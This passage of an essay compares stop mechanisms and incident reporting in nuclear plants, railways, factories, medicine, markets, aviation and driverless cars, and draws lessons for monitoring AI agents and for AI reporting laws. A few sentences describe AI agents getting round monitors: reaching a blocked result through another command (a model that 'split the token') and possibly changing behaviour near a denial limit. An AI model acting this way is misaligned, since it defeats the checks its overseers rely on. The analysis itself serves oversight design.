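The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports more than 500 scrams at American reactors in 1985 and about 50 in fiscal year 2007, when 104 reactors were operating. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows the later part of the decline, from 0.64 automatic scrams per reactor in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008.

The 2007 figure appears to leave out manual scrams, which operators start by hand. Fifty scrams among 104 reactors is 0.48 per reactor, the rate that *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives for automatic scrams that year. In NRC (2000) data on 178 scrams at power in 1998 and 1999, operators had started 67, or 37.6%. If the manual share was the same in 2007, the total was about 80, still far below the level of 1985.

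Fewer scrams could mean fewer faults or more reluctance to shut reactors down. The NRC's other figures favour the first explanation. Significant events, such as damaged safety equipment or a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. If plants had tolerated dangerous conditions for longer, we would expect such events to become more common. Two things weaken this evidence somewhat: the measures overlap slightly, since a complicated shutdown counts in both, and the NRC was describing the success of its own oversight.

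The industry says plants reduced unnecessary scrams by finding and removing their causes. An AI operator can do the same when a monitor keeps stopping harmless work, for example by giving agents a safe command for a routine task that now requires a dangerous one. This reduces false positives without changing the monitor's threshold.

### Counting scrams without discouraging them

The NRC uses scrams as one of its performance indicators, which plants report voluntarily and which help it judge how closely to oversee each plant. It divides a reactor's unplanned scrams over the past four quarters by the hours the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction), then multiplies by 7,000. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) explains that 7,000 hours is roughly a year of operation at 80% availability. Two scrams in 8,000 critical hours give a value of 1.75. The NRC calculates no value for reactors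 with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because one scram could then make a plant look bad. For example, one scram in 2,000 hours would give 3.5.

The industry has worried since the 1980s that such counts might stop operators from shutting down a reactor. Taylor (1989), in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, told the NRC's commissioners about a complaint from Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. Pate had looked at 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often with a call to reduce them. He compared this to an aviation regulator pressing pilots to fly. INPO didn't publish counts of manual scrams, to avoid giving operators another reason to hesitate.

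Pate had little evidence for the main point. He knew of several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to trip a reactor, but he conceded that he couldn't attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC. He had a better example from maintenance. At one plant, the NRC's regional office had pressed for a smaller backlog of repair orders, and staff became reluctant to report faults. INPO's inspectors then found that an exceptionally large share of the faults they identified were missing from the plant's repair system. This is an example of the distortion discussed earlier, in which a team improves its count without improving its work.

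Taylor, the NRC's acting executive director for operations, denied that his staff were widely misusing the indicators, but promised clearer guidance. NRC staff also considered plant managers responsible for shielding operators from undue pressure, whatever its source. INPO spoke for the companies whose records the indicators exposed, so it had other reasons to want the indicators to get less attention.

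The dispute returned in March 2000, weeks before the NRC introduced its present oversight system. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the indicator. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000), Chairman Richard Meserve noted that the institute had not raised the matter at a public meeting a few days earlier, and that plants involved in designing the indicator had not thought it a real deterrent. The commissioners kept manual scrams in for the time being and asked for a review. Commissioner Nils Diaz wanted the NRC to pay more attention to why operators tripped reactors than to how often they did.

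Leaving out manual scrams would have given operators a different incentive. An operator who saw an automatic trip coming could have kept it out of the count by pressing the button first. This might make the reactor slightly safer, but the indicator would no longer show how often something had gone wrong. In 1998 and 1999, it would have missed at least the 67 manual scrams. When both kinds count, an operator gains by waiting only if the problem might go away before the automatic system reacts, which is when hesitation matters most.

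The NRC tested a compromise for six months from October 2000. The replacement indicator counted any unplanned shutdown that took 15 minutes or less, by any method, so that it no longer singled out the scram button. Plants in the trial reported the same eight events under both definitions. But when NRC staff applied the new definition to the 92 scrams reported in 2000 before the trial, they found that it would probably have missed 13. A simple clarification would have recovered six of these, but nobody found one for the other seven. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) announced that the old indicator would stay and added that the replacement would not have removed the worry about operators.

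The trial could not have shown whether counting scrams affects operators, because the NRC kept judging the participating plants by the old indicator. Their operators had the same reasons to hesitate as before. A better test would have applied the two indicators to different plants, then compared how quickly operators tripped simulated reactors in training. Twenty-five years later, the main indicator still counts both manual and automatic scrams, according to *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute. The institute now wants to drop the separate indicator for scrams with complications, partly because the main one already covers every scram.

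This history gives AI regulators a reason to be careful about counting stops, though it doesn't prove that counting them makes people avoid them. If an authority ranked operators by how often their monitors ended a run, an operator could improve its rank by raising the threshold for stopping. Reactor operators have limited room to do that because the plant's licence includes its operating limits, whereas most AI operators choose their own limits.

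### A horn that drivers learned to cancel

From the 1950s, British Railways installed the Automatic Warning System, which makes a sound in the driver's cab as the train approaches a signal. A bell or chime means the line is clear, and a horn means the signal shows caution or danger. If the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. A driver who presses the button cancels the braking and takes responsibility for the train.

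The horn sounds the same for a yellow signal as for a red one, which requires a stop, and drivers cancel it with the same button. On a busy line, a driver may follow another train past one yellow signal after another, rightly cancelling the horn each time and driving on. Drivers came to press the button by habit, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. The horn rarely sounded in error, but it seldom meant that a driver had to stop at once.

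On 19 September 1997, a Great Western Trains passenger train travelling at high speed from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The official inquiry, led by John Uff, found that the warning system in the leading cab had a fault and that staff had switched it off, so the driver heard no horn at the two caution signals before the red one. The train also carried a more advanced system, Automatic Train Protection, which would have braked it but was also switched off.

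Two years later, at Ladbroke Grove, another driver passed a red signal and 31 people died. His warning system was working, but he had cancelled the horn. Because drivers could silence this monitor by reflex, it failed in much the same way as one that someone had turned off.

Britain's railways had already begun planning the Train Protection and Warning System, which doesn't need the driver's consent to act, and they finished installing it at the end of 2003. It brakes a train that passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver can't cancel the braking and has to wait about a minute before releasing it. If a signal has failed at red, the signaller can authorise the driver to pass it, and the driver then presses a temporary override.

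Crews could still turn the whole system off. In March 2015, a steam-hauled excursion train ran through a red signal and stopped across a junction at Wootton Bassett, shortly after an express had gone by. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the crew had earlier shut a valve to release an unwanted brake application, and that shutting it had also disabled the protection. An operator who makes individual stops impossible to cancel should expect some people to look for a way to turn off the whole system, and should make sure somebody else can see when they do.

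Automatic brakes that override the driver work on a railway because engineers know where the danger is. They can put equipment at each signal that protects a junction, and a train can't leave the track to go around it. An AI agent blocked from running one command may get the same result with another, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split the token.

### Toyota's cord

Workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line. A worker who notices a defect, or who can't finish a task in time, pulls a cord above the line. This lights a board (called an *andon*) and plays a tune, and the team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving while they work on the problem. If they solve it before the car reaches the end of the work station, the leader pulls the cord again to cancel the stop. Otherwise, that section of the line halts.

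The delay filters out most false stops. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's factory in Kentucky reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Anthropic's two-stage classifier filters its flags in a similar way, but its second stage only decides whether there is a problem, while Toyota's also fixes it.

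Halting is the default when time runs out, both at Toyota and under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Toyota can let the line run in the meantime because the car is still inside the station and the defect can't yet reach anybody else, but an AI agent's mistake may already have spread outside the company by then.

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to develop Toyota's production system, told managers that workers should not be afraid to stop the line. A defect that passes to the next station gets covered by other parts and costs more to repair, while a stop draws attention to its cause. Ohno also distrusted lines that never stopped, because either they were perfect or somebody was hiding problems. A team with very few stops therefore has to explain why, whereas a manager with an ordinary production target would see few stops as a good result.

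Whether the cord works depends on how managers respond, which no mechanism can guarantee. A worker who pulls it gets help within seconds and no blame, and can see that colleagues pull it too. If pulls led to reprimands, workers would be punished for saving the company money, and the reporting inequality suggests they would pull the cord less often. The closest equivalent in an AI system is an agent that stops by itself and asks the user, as Codex did after three of its seven denials. The comparison is loose because an agent's task is often less closely defined than a factory worker's. The worker has done the same task hundreds of times and has a written standard for it, so "something is wrong" usually has a clear meaning.

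### The one-key restart of the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from court documents and official correspondence.

The machine could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", to continue with the same settings, up to five times before the machine required a reset. Pauses were common and usually harmless, and the screen explained them with little more than the word "malfunction" and a number. One operator told investigators that she had become used to them.

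In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused after a few seconds and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and kept doing so each time the machine paused with the same message, until the fifth pause locked it. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, another Therac-25 paused with "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested an underdose. The operator pressed P, and a second beam hit the patient as he tried to get up, already burned by the first, and he died five months later.

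Habit only partly explains why the operators pressed P. According to the screen, the patient had received too little radiation in both cases, so pressing P was a sensible response to that reading. The alarm experiments described earlier suggest that people do worst when they can't easily check an alarm, and these operators had almost no way to check. In Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

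The Therac-25 was also poorly equipped to monitor itself, because its manufacturer had replaced the separate electrical interlocks of the older Therac-20 with software. The Therac-20 contained at least one of the same software errors, but its interlocks prevented it from overdosing patients. When the manufacturer corrected the Therac-25, it added an independent hardware shutdown and turned every dose-related pause into a full suspension, after which operators had to enter the treatment settings again.

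Making restarts harder was reasonable here because a false stop delayed a patient by some minutes, while a missed failure could kill in less than a second. An agent could similarly require the user to restate the action after a serious denial, as Anthropic does when it asks for the exact command before lifting a soft denial. However, a separate instrument can check a radiation beam against the prescribed dose, while many instructions to agents contain no number to check against.

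### Trading halts

American stock exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. The 7% limit triggered four halts in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. No trader could override these halts, and each ended after 15 minutes.

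It is hard to say whether any of the four halts was a false positive. On three of the days, the index closed more than 7% down, so the pause didn't reverse the fall. On the 18th, it partly recovered and closed about 5% down. But closing prices don't show whether a halt was justified, because a halt is meant to give people time to find buyers and check information, and a price can fall for good reasons. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, but its members had helped to design the rules, and nobody could observe the same days without halts.

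Trading in a single share or fund pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. Trading paused 1,278 times in 471 securities on the morning of 24 August 2015, according to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares. The index fell by only about 5% at the opening, so the market-wide halt did not apply.

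Halts averaged 2.7 per security, so many restarts failed. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, and when some of those were halted or hadn't opened, traders couldn't tell what the fund was worth. They stayed away or offered very low prices, and the fund halted again. Each pause followed its own rule, but together the pauses removed information that traders needed. The exchanges later changed their reopening rules so that a pause continues if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance. A company with many cooperating agents could have the same problem if a monitor paused an agent whose results the others were waiting for.

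China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them after four trading days. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it reached the second limit within about two minutes of reopening, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

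The two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, in a market where prices often moved more. Anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause knew that trading might halt again within minutes. Economists call this a magnet effect because the price is drawn towards the limit as it gets closer.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a model that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which makes the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, an approaching halt makes the more optimistic investors unwilling to hold shares they may be unable to sell. The price then reflects the pessimists' views, so it falls further and moves more sharply near the limit.

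Evidence from real markets is less uniform. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied shares on the Taiwan exchange that couldn't move more than a fixed percentage in a day. Prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence that they accelerated towards the lower limit was weak. China's experience fits the theory, but bad news that continued through the pause would have produced the same fall. A price gets near a limit because something is already moving it, so researchers can't measure the limit's effect simply by comparing that price with prices on quiet days.

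AI agents could conceivably react in a similar way. Codex aborts a turn after three denials in a row, and an agent that knew this might change what it tried after the second. The market studies aren't evidence that agents do this, because traders hurry to keep a halt from trapping their own money, whereas an agent would hurry only if training had taught it to value finishing the task. Developers could test for the effect by telling half of the agents about the limit and comparing what the two groups do next.

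### Knight Capital's missing stop

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, technicians had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated a disused function that kept buying and selling because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. The system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

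Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit on its holdings, but no automatic control connected the limit to the trading system. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

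Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost some $300 million before OpenAI's 30-minute rule required anyone to stop the program, so a time limit that suits an intrusion lasting days can be useless for a trading program. The earlier formula also supports an automatic stop. If a false halt had cost Knight $500,000 in lost business, stopping would have been worthwhile whenever the probability of such a failure exceeded roughly 0.1%.

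The stop would have been simple, because the firm could compare its holdings with a set limit. Operators can set similar limits on how much money an agent spends, how many files it deletes or how many messages it sends, without needing a monitor to judge intent. These limits catch only failures that involve large amounts, so they would miss an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong person.

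### What the fields have in common

The table compares the fields on the features that decide how cautious a halt should be.

| Field | Safe once stopped? | Cost of a false stop | Speed of harm | Who controls restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Yes, if cooling continues | Lost electricity and a demand on safety equipment | Seconds to hours | Plant managers, under a procedure that the regulator reviews |
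| Train braking | Usually | Delay | Seconds | Driver, with the signaller's permission at a red signal |
| Toyota's line | Yes | Lost production | Minutes | Team leader |
| Therac-25 pause | Yes | Delayed treatment | Under a second | Operator, with one key |
| Trading halts | Partly, because investors can't sell | Lost trades and missing prices | Minutes | Exchange, by a timer and an auction |
| Knight Capital | Partly, because the firm still held the shares | Lost business | About $10 million a minute | The firm |
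| AI agent | Depends on the task | One retry to many hours of work | Under a second to weeks | Usually the user or operator |

Train drivers and radiation operators, who could restart their own work alone and with almost no effort, fell into the habit of cancelling halts. Reactor staff had to explain each trip before restarting, and their industry worked for years to remove the causes of unnecessary trips. The restart rules are probably only part of the reason, because a false reactor trip is also very expensive and happens less than once a year at a typical plant, while a driver might hear the horn many times in an hour. If AI developers required an explanation for every override, and users saw prompts as often as they do now, users would write most of the explanations as automatically as they click.

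Operators could instead reserve such rules for a small class of stops. A coding agent that tries to delete a database resembles the Therac-25 more than Toyota's line, since the damage is immediate and a delay does little harm. Operators could require a second person to approve the restart. For an edit under version control, a quick retry by the agent is enough, and requiring a manager's signature after a false stop would only teach people to turn the monitor off.

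## Evidence from reporting schemes in aviation, medicine and driverless cars

A reactor trip is hard to hide because the plant stops producing electricity. But when a nurse gives the wrong dose, or an air traffic controller lets two aircraft get too close, nobody else may notice. Regulators and employers have tried for decades to get people to report such failures.

A large number of reports doesn't show that people are reporting honestly. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives a total of 3,617 reports for 2002. That would be about 90% of reportable events in Danish aviation if 4,000 happened that year, but about 9% if 40,000 did. A rise in reports can likewise mean either more failures or more honest reporting. To find the share of failures that people report,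 researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on people choosing to report.

### Hospital reports checked against patients' records

Patients' medical records provide such a count. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) studied 795 adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. Trained reviewers searched each record for signs of possible harm from treatment, such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and a doctor confirmed the cases. This method found 354 cases, and software that searched the hospitals' discharge codes found 35. Staff had reported four through the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, about 1% of the 393 known cases.

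The three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety is an unlikely explanation. But the 1% is a share of all the harm Classen and colleagues counted, which included any injury that medical care caused or contributed to, whether or not it was preventable. The unreported injuries could therefore include known side effects of drugs, and a nurse who doesn't report one of those isn't concealing an error.

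*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a national study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found a higher reporting rate, though still a low one. It used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors who read the records identified 302 cases of harm, and hospitals answered questions about 293 of them. Staff had reported 40 of the 293, or 14%, including only two of the 18 cases in which a patient died or suffered permanent disability.

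Hospital administrators told the inspector general why they thought staff had not reported events. In 62% of all cases, staff probably hadn't seen the event as something to report, for example because nobody had made an obvious error or because the complication was common. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but this time did not. Staff reported every fall, as hospitals train them to do, but only one of 17 cases involving catheters. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of events that staff must report.

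If the administrators were right, unclear definitions suppressed far more reports than fear did. If staff had reported everything they already recognised as reportable, the share reported would have risen from 14% to 38%. Capturing the rest would have required telling staff what counts as harm. However, the administrators were guessing at their staff's reasons, and managers are unlikely to say that their staff fear them. HHS OIG also warns that hospitals may have lost or withheld some reports in the two years before it asked for them, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 14%.

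The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients who were in hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* came out in July 2025, and BenefitsPRO (2025) gives the share that hospitals missed as 49%. The drop from 86% may not mean that staff became more willing to report, because the newer study also counted harm that hospitals had found by other means. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 captured cases and real-time monitoring flagged 40%.

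Hospitals also passed on little of what they knew. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases to an outside authority, but hospitals had reported only five of those. They had voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. With only 15 cases, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, but even 58% is poor for a legal requirement.

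An AI operator could measure its own under-reporting the same way, by having reviewers read a random sample of agents' sessions and comparing their findings with staff reports. Anthropic searched the records of its hacking tests in a process that resembled a chart review, and also found serious incidents that nobody had reported.

### Whether firms that confess behave better afterwards

Medical records can show how many failures go unreported, but not whether people who report deserve leniency. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied this question among American firms covered by the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which can reduce penalties for firms that disclose their own violations and commit to monitoring themselves. Firms that did so later had better compliance and environmental records, and regulators moved their enforcement elsewhere.

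Firms chose whether to disclose, so disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company that had just hired a better environmental manager might both disclose more and pollute less. The lighter inspections also complicate the result, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often. The earlier working paper, Toffel and Short (2008), is more convincing on this point because it also counts abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which don't depend on an inspector's visit in the way that recorded violations do. These events fell on average at facilities that had committed to policing themselves.

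The working paper also found that the improvement was clear among facilities with clean records, but it found no evidence of improvement among those with a history of violations. Regulators seem to have recognised this, since they cut inspections significantly only for the first group. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short adds that watching firms does more to make them keep their promises than warning them does.

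This supports giving a discount for a confession, but not treating the confession as proof of reform. If an authority stopped inspecting AI operators whenever they reported a failure, it would also relax its checks on operators with bad records, a group for which Toffel and Short found no benefit. Most AI operators have no long compliance record, so an authority would at first have little basis for telling which operators belong to that group.

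### Denmark's law of 2001

Before 2001, Danish aviation staff who reported their own mistakes risked prosecution, and journalists could obtain the reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how controllers, fearing sanctions, did not report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000, the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television. Parliament then considered the issue, and a new law came into force in August 2001.

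The law made reporting compulsory and introduced a fine for failing to report. In return, people who report an event within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's name is an offence. An employer can still retrain controllers or remove them from duty if they are no longer competent, but not as punishment.

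Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives the best-known result. Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, about 65 times as many. Reports of losses of separation alone roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The 15 earlier reports therefore all seem to have been about losses of separation, whereas the 980 also included technical faults and small deviations that controllers now had to report. Pilots, who had reported more freely before, filed over 75% more reports.

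A tripling is still too large to be chance, and more flying is an unlikely cause, since European air traffic fell after the attacks of September 2001. It is harder to tell which part of the reform caused the increase. Besides gaining immunity, controllers could now be fined for not reporting. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, held briefings to address their worries about confidentiality and let them report electronically. It also set up a department of six investigators, who told each reporter what they had concluded. No other country served as a comparison, and the "before" figure covers a single year. Denmark's own paper attributes the increase to the system as a whole.

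The law also gave controllers and pilots each a reason to report before the other did. When two aircraft come too close, both the pilot and the controller usually know. If the pilot reports a mistake by the controller, the controller has immunity only if he has reported it too. He has 72 hours to decide whether to report, so he can't safely wait to see what the pilot does. In terms of the earlier reporting inequality, the law both lowered the penalty for reporting and raised the chance that silence would be discovered. Its success therefore doesn't show that immunity alone would have worked.

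Investigators already collect radar recordings when they look into a loss of separation. If Naviair had kept recordings from before and after August 2001, researchers could count the losses in both periods and work out what share controllers had reported, as chart review did for nurses.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

American pilots can send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them. The scheme followed an airline crash near Washington in December 1974. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach weeks earlier, but the warning had reached only that airline's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) attributes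 the change to NASA's ability to guarantee anonymity and so attract more reports.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA may use these to ask the reporter questions, then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything in the account that could identify the people involved. The pilot then holds the only proof of having reported. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the strip shows they reported in time.

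In the earlier models a confession always brings the reduced penalty, but here it normally brings none, because it doesn't make discovery more likely. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out about a violation and impose a suspension that would cost her $5,000. Silence then costs her $500 on average, while a report requires only the time needed to write it. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, written for members of a pilots' association, notes that pilots often file for the sake of this waiver. They therefore have the most reason to report mistakes that somebody else may have seen, so the reports will tend to over-represent those mistakes.

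A complete waiver also weakens the incentive to fly carefully, so the FAA attaches conditions. The violation has to be inadvertent, and the pilot can't have another on record from the previous five years. Since the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, a pilot can't rely on the waiver repeatedly.

The pilot must also report within ten days, often before she can know whether the FAA has noticed. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that under the older rule, the ten days ran from the flight. They can now run from when the pilot became aware of the violation, or should have. This is fairer to a pilot who strayed into restricted airspace without realising it, but it leaves room for argument over what she should have noticed.

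NASA's aviation reporting scheme doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names left in. The scheme therefore collects near misses and lesser violations, and it can't show whether people would be equally open about a failure that killed someone.

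The FAA reports that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That probably matters a great deal. An article in PSQH, a patient-safety magazine, describes reporting falling sharply or stopping after court proceedings threatened to expose people who had used a confidential scheme. But nobody ran the FAA's scheme and NASA's side by side for long enough to measure how much difference it makes who receives the reports.

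### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and causing further serious injuries. Cruise had treated the side of the road as the safe state after a minor collision, but in this case the only safe action was to remain stopped.

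Staff at Cruise knew about the dragging before they met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and out of the video it showed to journalists.

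California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a fine of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and agreed to pay one of $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024, it also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.

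The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the cost of a suspension. Suppose an honest report would have led to the same suspension but no fine, and the suspension cost Cruise $100 million. Silence would then have been cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above about 98%. If the suspension had cost only $10 million, the threshold would have been about 83%. Fines of this size gave Cruise very little reason to volunteer the worst part of what happened.

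The suspension could be a stronger incentive for honest reporting if the authority made it depend on honesty. California's regulator cited misrepresentation as one reason for suspending Cruise's permits, so a candid company might have kept them or recovered them sooner. Nobody can know, because the car's behaviour was dangerous enough on its own to justify the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, but it cited the cost of the business and growing competition, so we shouldn't count the whole loss as a penalty for concealment.

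Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that staff had meant to mislead regulators. The company's later admission to prosecutors is hard to reconcile with a simple communication failure. Outsiders will often disagree like this about intent, which is a reason to penalise a seriously incomplete report whatever the motive and to reserve criminal charges for deliberate falsehood.

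### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA could fine Cruise under an order it issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and of ordinary cars whose driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At the time of the Cruise collision, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. Penalties can exceed $20,000 a day for each violation, up to a total of more than $100 million.

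In 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes, including those of driver-assisted cars that were reportable only because the car needed towing, and set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes of automated vehicles. The longer deadline should reduce mistakes in first reports, and companies can spend less time reporting trivial crashes. A longer deadline wouldn't have prevented Cruise's omission, since the staff already knew what had happened. Because of the new thresholds, a fall in reports after the change may not mean that crashes fell.

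NHTSA has had trouble getting prompt reports even though its order makes reporting compulsory. In August 2025, it opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. If that is true, the delay came from faulty monitoring rather than dishonesty, but a regulator can't tell which without examining the company's internal records.

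Companies can also report a crash on time but disclose very little to the public. The order lets them claim confidentiality for the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. Tesla redacted the accounts of its robotaxi crashes in 2025, while its rival Waymo let NHTSA publish its accounts. When the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for information withheld from earlier reports, Tesla argued that competitors could use it. Some of the details may well be commercially valuable, but without them other companies can't check whether their cars have the same fault.

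The number of crashes companies report isn't enough to rank them by safety. NHTSA's data don't include how far each company's cars drove. Some cars automatically transmit data after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so better monitoring makes a company look more dangerous. Arlen and Kraakman identified this problem in theory, in which a company's own monitoring produces the evidence against it.

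### Combining protection with punishment

Denmark's reform is the best evidence for protecting people who report, while the Cruise case and the hospitals' neglect of compulsory reports show what can happen when staying silent has few consequences. A scheme can protect people who report their mistakes and also penalise those who hide them, because the protection applies to the original mistake and the penalty applies to hiding it. Most schemes in use make this distinction.

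The table includes three more schemes that Global Aviation Information Network describes, in New Zealand, in Britain and at Alaska Airlines.

| Scheme | What a reporter gains | What falls outside the protection | What silence risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, aviation | No prosecution or discipline | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse | A fine and the loss of immunity |
| NASA, aviation | No fine or suspension | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations | The normal penalty, if the FAA finds out |
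| New Zealand, aviation | Report not used for prosecution | False information, causing unnecessary danger | Breach of a legal duty |
| Britain, aviation | No prosecution for inadvertent breaches known only from the report | Gross negligence | Breach of a legal duty |
| Alaska Airlines, some employees | Generally no discipline | Intentional disregard for safety, repeated carelessness, crimes | Discipline for late or incomplete reports |
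| US environmental Audit Policy | Reduced penalty | Firms that don't commit to monitoring themselves | The full penalty, if discovered |
| US crash-reporting order | No protection | Not applicable | Daily fines |

The exclusions need not discourage many reports. In his foreword to the same guide, the psychologist James Reason estimates that organisations judge as culpable only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events. The exclusions must be clear, though. New Zealand's regulator promised to tolerate honest errors, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offence, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report.

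A clear rule is harder to write for a company than for a pilot. Most aviation schemes protect a person who made a mistake, and that person usually knows at once what happened. At a company like Cruise, engineers, lawyers and managers each decide what goes into a report, and the company may gain from an omission that none of them would risk alone. If a regulator offered immunity only to the company, an engineer who noticed the omission would still have to worry about her job. If it protected only the engineer, the company would still lose its permits when she spoke up, and might stop telling engineers what it had reported.

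## What AI incident-reporting rules require and reward

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report certain failures to the state, and the European Union has similar rules. Danish aviation law penalises people for not reporting and protects those who report. The three state laws also penalise not reporting, but they don't promise a developer leniency for reporting its own failure, and they don't stop the state from using the report against it.

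### The four sets of rules

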